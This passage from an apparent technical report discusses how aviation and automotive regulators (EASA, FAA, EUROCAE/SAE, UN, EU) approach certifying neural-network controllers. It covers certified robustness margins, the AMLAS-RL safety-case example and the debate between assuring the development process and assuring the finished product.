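Bezzecchi and colleagues' comparison lists formal methods among the techniques that EASA is exploring as acceptable means of compliance. The agency also commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. Its three topics were representative data, generalisation, and the robustness of models and learning algorithms (EASA, 2024). The partners assessed methods and tools on aviation examples and proposed a development pipeline. Their work gives applicants candidate methods for showing robustness,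 but an authority still has to decide how much robustness is enough.

An applicant who relies on the training software to produce a safe model must qualify that software, meaning show that it is trustworthy enough for the purpose. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would rather applicants minimised this reliance. Formal proof fits that preference well because a proof about the finished network doesn't depend on how training went, though it does depend on the verifier. In aviation, engineers must generally qualify a tool if they use its output without checking it independently, and EASA applies the same principle to AI-based tools. A verifier that writes out its proof for a small program to check could therefore be easier to accept, because engineers would mainly have to qualify the checker.

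Criticality is the bigger obstacle. EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned components contain no items at level A or B and were trained offline by supervised learning. An applicant can't claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. The runway system described earlier is level A, so this policy would exclude it however large its certified margin.

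On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). According to mefby's blog post on the opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system and aims for bounded and managed uncertainty. The declared domain acts as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer cannot trace an output to a rule, but can show that it arose in conditions the system was built to handle. The declared domain therefore carries more weight than it does in conventional certification, although a network can still err well inside it.

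The draft would also allow an independent system to monitor the AI at Level 3 in place of a person. This is the monitor-and-backup arrangement from the previous section, so it needs the same allowance for reaction time. Another proposal would let a system that makes flying safer overall move down one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Moving from B to C could matter a great deal to an applicant, since the present limits end at level C.

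### A standard that stops at level C

ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to give Europe and the United States a common method, as DO-178C does for conventional software. In August 2025, after a first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

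The first issue of the standard covers functions up to level C that use supervised learning and keep their weights fixed in service. Developers must begin with a hazard assessment, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment places the function at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on guidance for those levels. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue, so the first excludes controllers trained this way, even at low criticality.

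The method follows a W-shaped path. In the first half, developers set requirements, manage the data, then train and verify the model. In the second half, they implement the model on aircraft hardware, verify it again and show that it keeps the performance of the trained one. It makes sense to require the same of any certified margin, because a proof about 32-bit weights may not hold after engineers convert them to 8-bit numbers to fit a small processor. The engineers need to rerun the verifier on the converted model or bound the difference.

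EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late to support its rulemaking. The FAA is concerned that the standard focuses on how developers work rather than on the system they deliver.

### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA uses its existing certification process for AI and has not written separate rules. It settles new questions with each applicant in an issue paper, which records what evidence the agency will accept for that project. Its 2024 roadmap favours starting with low-risk uses and distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. A controller trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would count as learned. That classification does not rule out approval, but it does not provide a method for it.

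Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has named six characteristics of a trained model in meetings with industry. Precision is how closely outputs match the expected ones in the modelling data. Expected error is a statistical estimate of the error in use, and level of confidence is an assessment of how good a calculated output is. Behaviour includes what the model does inside and outside its declared domain. Data completeness means that the modelling data cover the valid inputs. The sixth characteristic, sensitivity to disturbed inputs, is the closest of the six to a margin. The FAA expects applicants to set a requirement for each characteristic and show that the deployed system meets it.

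A limit on a network's sensitivity to sensor error can select the wrong controller. In the earlier sensor-error example, a rule limiting the change in command to half the sensor error would reject the network that tolerates the larger error in closed loop and accept the other. EASA's stability objective has the same weakness if the developer applies it to the network alone. A requirement on the closed loop, such as staying within 0.5 for every sensor error up to 0.2, would select the right controller.

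### Cars, machines and the EU AI Act

UN Regulation No. 157 shows what a numerical requirement can look like. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. When a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment exceeds

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the closing speed and the other driver's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, this comes to 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The formula allows the car 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes that it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The deviation is a cut-in, the size is how little room it leaves, and the regulation fixes the size. It applies to the whole car, however the manufacturer built the controller. Assessors check compliance with an audit and selected tests, which is weaker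 than a proof over every permitted cut-in.

UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving. Because nobody could write a formula for every traffic situation, it relies more on the manufacturer's safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring in service. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, takes a similar approach. It helps manufacturers derive safety requirements for a learned component and argue that the component meets them, but it sets no general thresholds.

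Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It doesn't specify how large a deviation a system must tolerate or prescribe a method of proof. Aircraft and cars come under their own laws, which must take these requirements into account, which is why EASA is writing its rules. Most rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed later dates, up to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

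The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand intended and unintended external influences, and a machine whose behaviour evolves through learning must not act outside its defined task and movement space. An independent body must assess safety components that use such learning. Reachability analysis can check a boundary on movement, but the manufacturer still has to decide which influences to include and how large they may be.

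### How a margin enters a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps developers build one for components trained by supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, which adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error.

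The work has six stages. Developers set safety requirements for the system, translate them into requirements for the controller, plan the training and tests, and train the controller. A separate team then verifies the controller, and in the last stage it is tested in the complete system. If a requirement is not met, the developers return to an earlier stage. The planning stage differs most from AMLAS, because a controller trained by reinforcement learning generates its own data as it acts. The developers therefore plan how it will explore instead of collecting a fixed dataset. They do not see the verification team's plan, so they cannot tune the controller to that team's tests.

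The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. It receives 48 range readings and sets the speed of each wheel. In at least 60% of missions, it must reach its goal before its energy runs out. It may spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The training score rewards progress towards the goal and penalises entering unsafe zones or hitting the obstacle.

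| Test | Simulated missions | Reached goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000, to build the model | 60.4% | 17.5 steps | 5.8% |

The vehicle seemed to meet its requirements in tests that averaged over random positions. The verification team then tested one difficult condition, starting the vehicle between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that it fails the first two requirements in that situation, and advise returning to the planning stage.

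Some of the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 missions gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 57.7%, so the test does not establish a rate of 60%. A result of 57.6% in 250 missions is also too close to 60% to show that the true rate is lower. The limit on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the tests report an average, and an average of 15.5 steps is compatible with many missions above 20. The evidence on collisions from random starts is much stronger, since 27 in 500 missions is well below the limit.

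The last row comes from a formal method, but it is not a proof about the network. The verification team reduced each moment of a mission to the vehicle's status, its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and unsafe zones. It used 5,000 simulated missions to estimate the probabilities of moving between these states, and a program then calculated the overall probabilities. The calculation is exact for the simplified model, which leaves out the vehicle's direction and speed. Two of the printed formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as written they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that this is only a misprint, but a model checker would not detect the error.

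A certified margin would enter this safety case at the verification stage. Suppose the developers improved the controller, and a verifier proved that the vehicle never hits the obstacle if it starts at least 0.3 metres away and every range reading is accurate to within 0.02 metres. The safety case could cite that proof in place of the collision tests for those starts. It would also need measurements showing that the real sensors' errors stay within 0.02 metres, a reason to believe that missions never start closer than 0.3 metres, and evidence that the real vehicle moves like the model. Imrie and colleagues assume that their simulator captures the vehicle perfectly, and plan a larger demonstration with a physical robot.

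### What authorities have approved

The best-documented aviation approval is for a network that recommends a cruising altitude but does not control the aircraft. Collins Aerospace deliberately chose this low-risk function for its first application to the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the resulting issue paper sets out how the network can meet the rules for several types of equipment. The evidence did not include a certified margin, and because the network only gives advice, the approval is little guide to what the FAA would accept for a network that steers.

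In Europe, several manufacturers had applied for approval of their first AI systems by 2025, and the first decisions were due by the end of that year. Under EASA's initial policy, none of these systems can include a neural network at level A or B. In Issue 02, EASA works through two systems that come closer to control, Boeing's automatic taxiing and a visual landing guidance system from the company Daedalean. These are demonstrations in which developers applied parts of the guidance, not approvals. NASA flew an F-15 with a neural network adjusting its pitch command, but it was a research aircraft, so those flights do not show that the network could be certified for ordinary service.

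In the United States, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so Waymo's cars can carry passengers without a federal authority first approving the driving software. California requires a permit and can withdraw permission after problems appear, as the freeway ban showed. The main public evidence is Waymo's operating record, which is strong on average but doesn't establish a safety margin for any named deviation.

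### Process or product

The EUROCAE and SAE committee starts from the development process, an approach that has worked for conventional software. Reviewing the process can address questions that examining the finished network cannot, such as whether the training data included wet runways and who checked the labels. The committee also limits risk by stopping at level C and excluding systems that continue to learn.

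The FAA objects that an aircraft flies with the finished network, not with the records of its development. Two teams could follow the same process, start training from different random weights and get different controllers. A record of the retrained highway controller's training and crash-free simulations would have looked sound, but the verifier still found thousands of regions where the controller broke its safety rule.

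Requiring the product to have a given property has its own weakness, because someone must choose the property and the size of the deviation. The FAA lets the applicant choose both, subject to the FAA's agreement, which gives the applicant a reason to propose a requirement that its network already meets. Levy and Perl propose that the authority set the figures first, which would remove that temptation. Regulators would then have to decide how much glare or wind a system must withstand for each type of use, and they have little experience on which to base those figures.

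In practice the two positions overlap. EASA's objectives on stability and robustness concern the finished model, and the FAA's data completeness concerns the data used to develop it. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and mutual recognition, because a manufacturer that has to satisfy two systems separately may find the technology too expensive to use. A certified margin would suit the FAA's approach especially well, since anyone with the network, the model and a verifier can check it again after each change. But developers choose the deviation classes using hazard analysis, incident records and expert review, and an authority can judge that choice only by examining how they made it.
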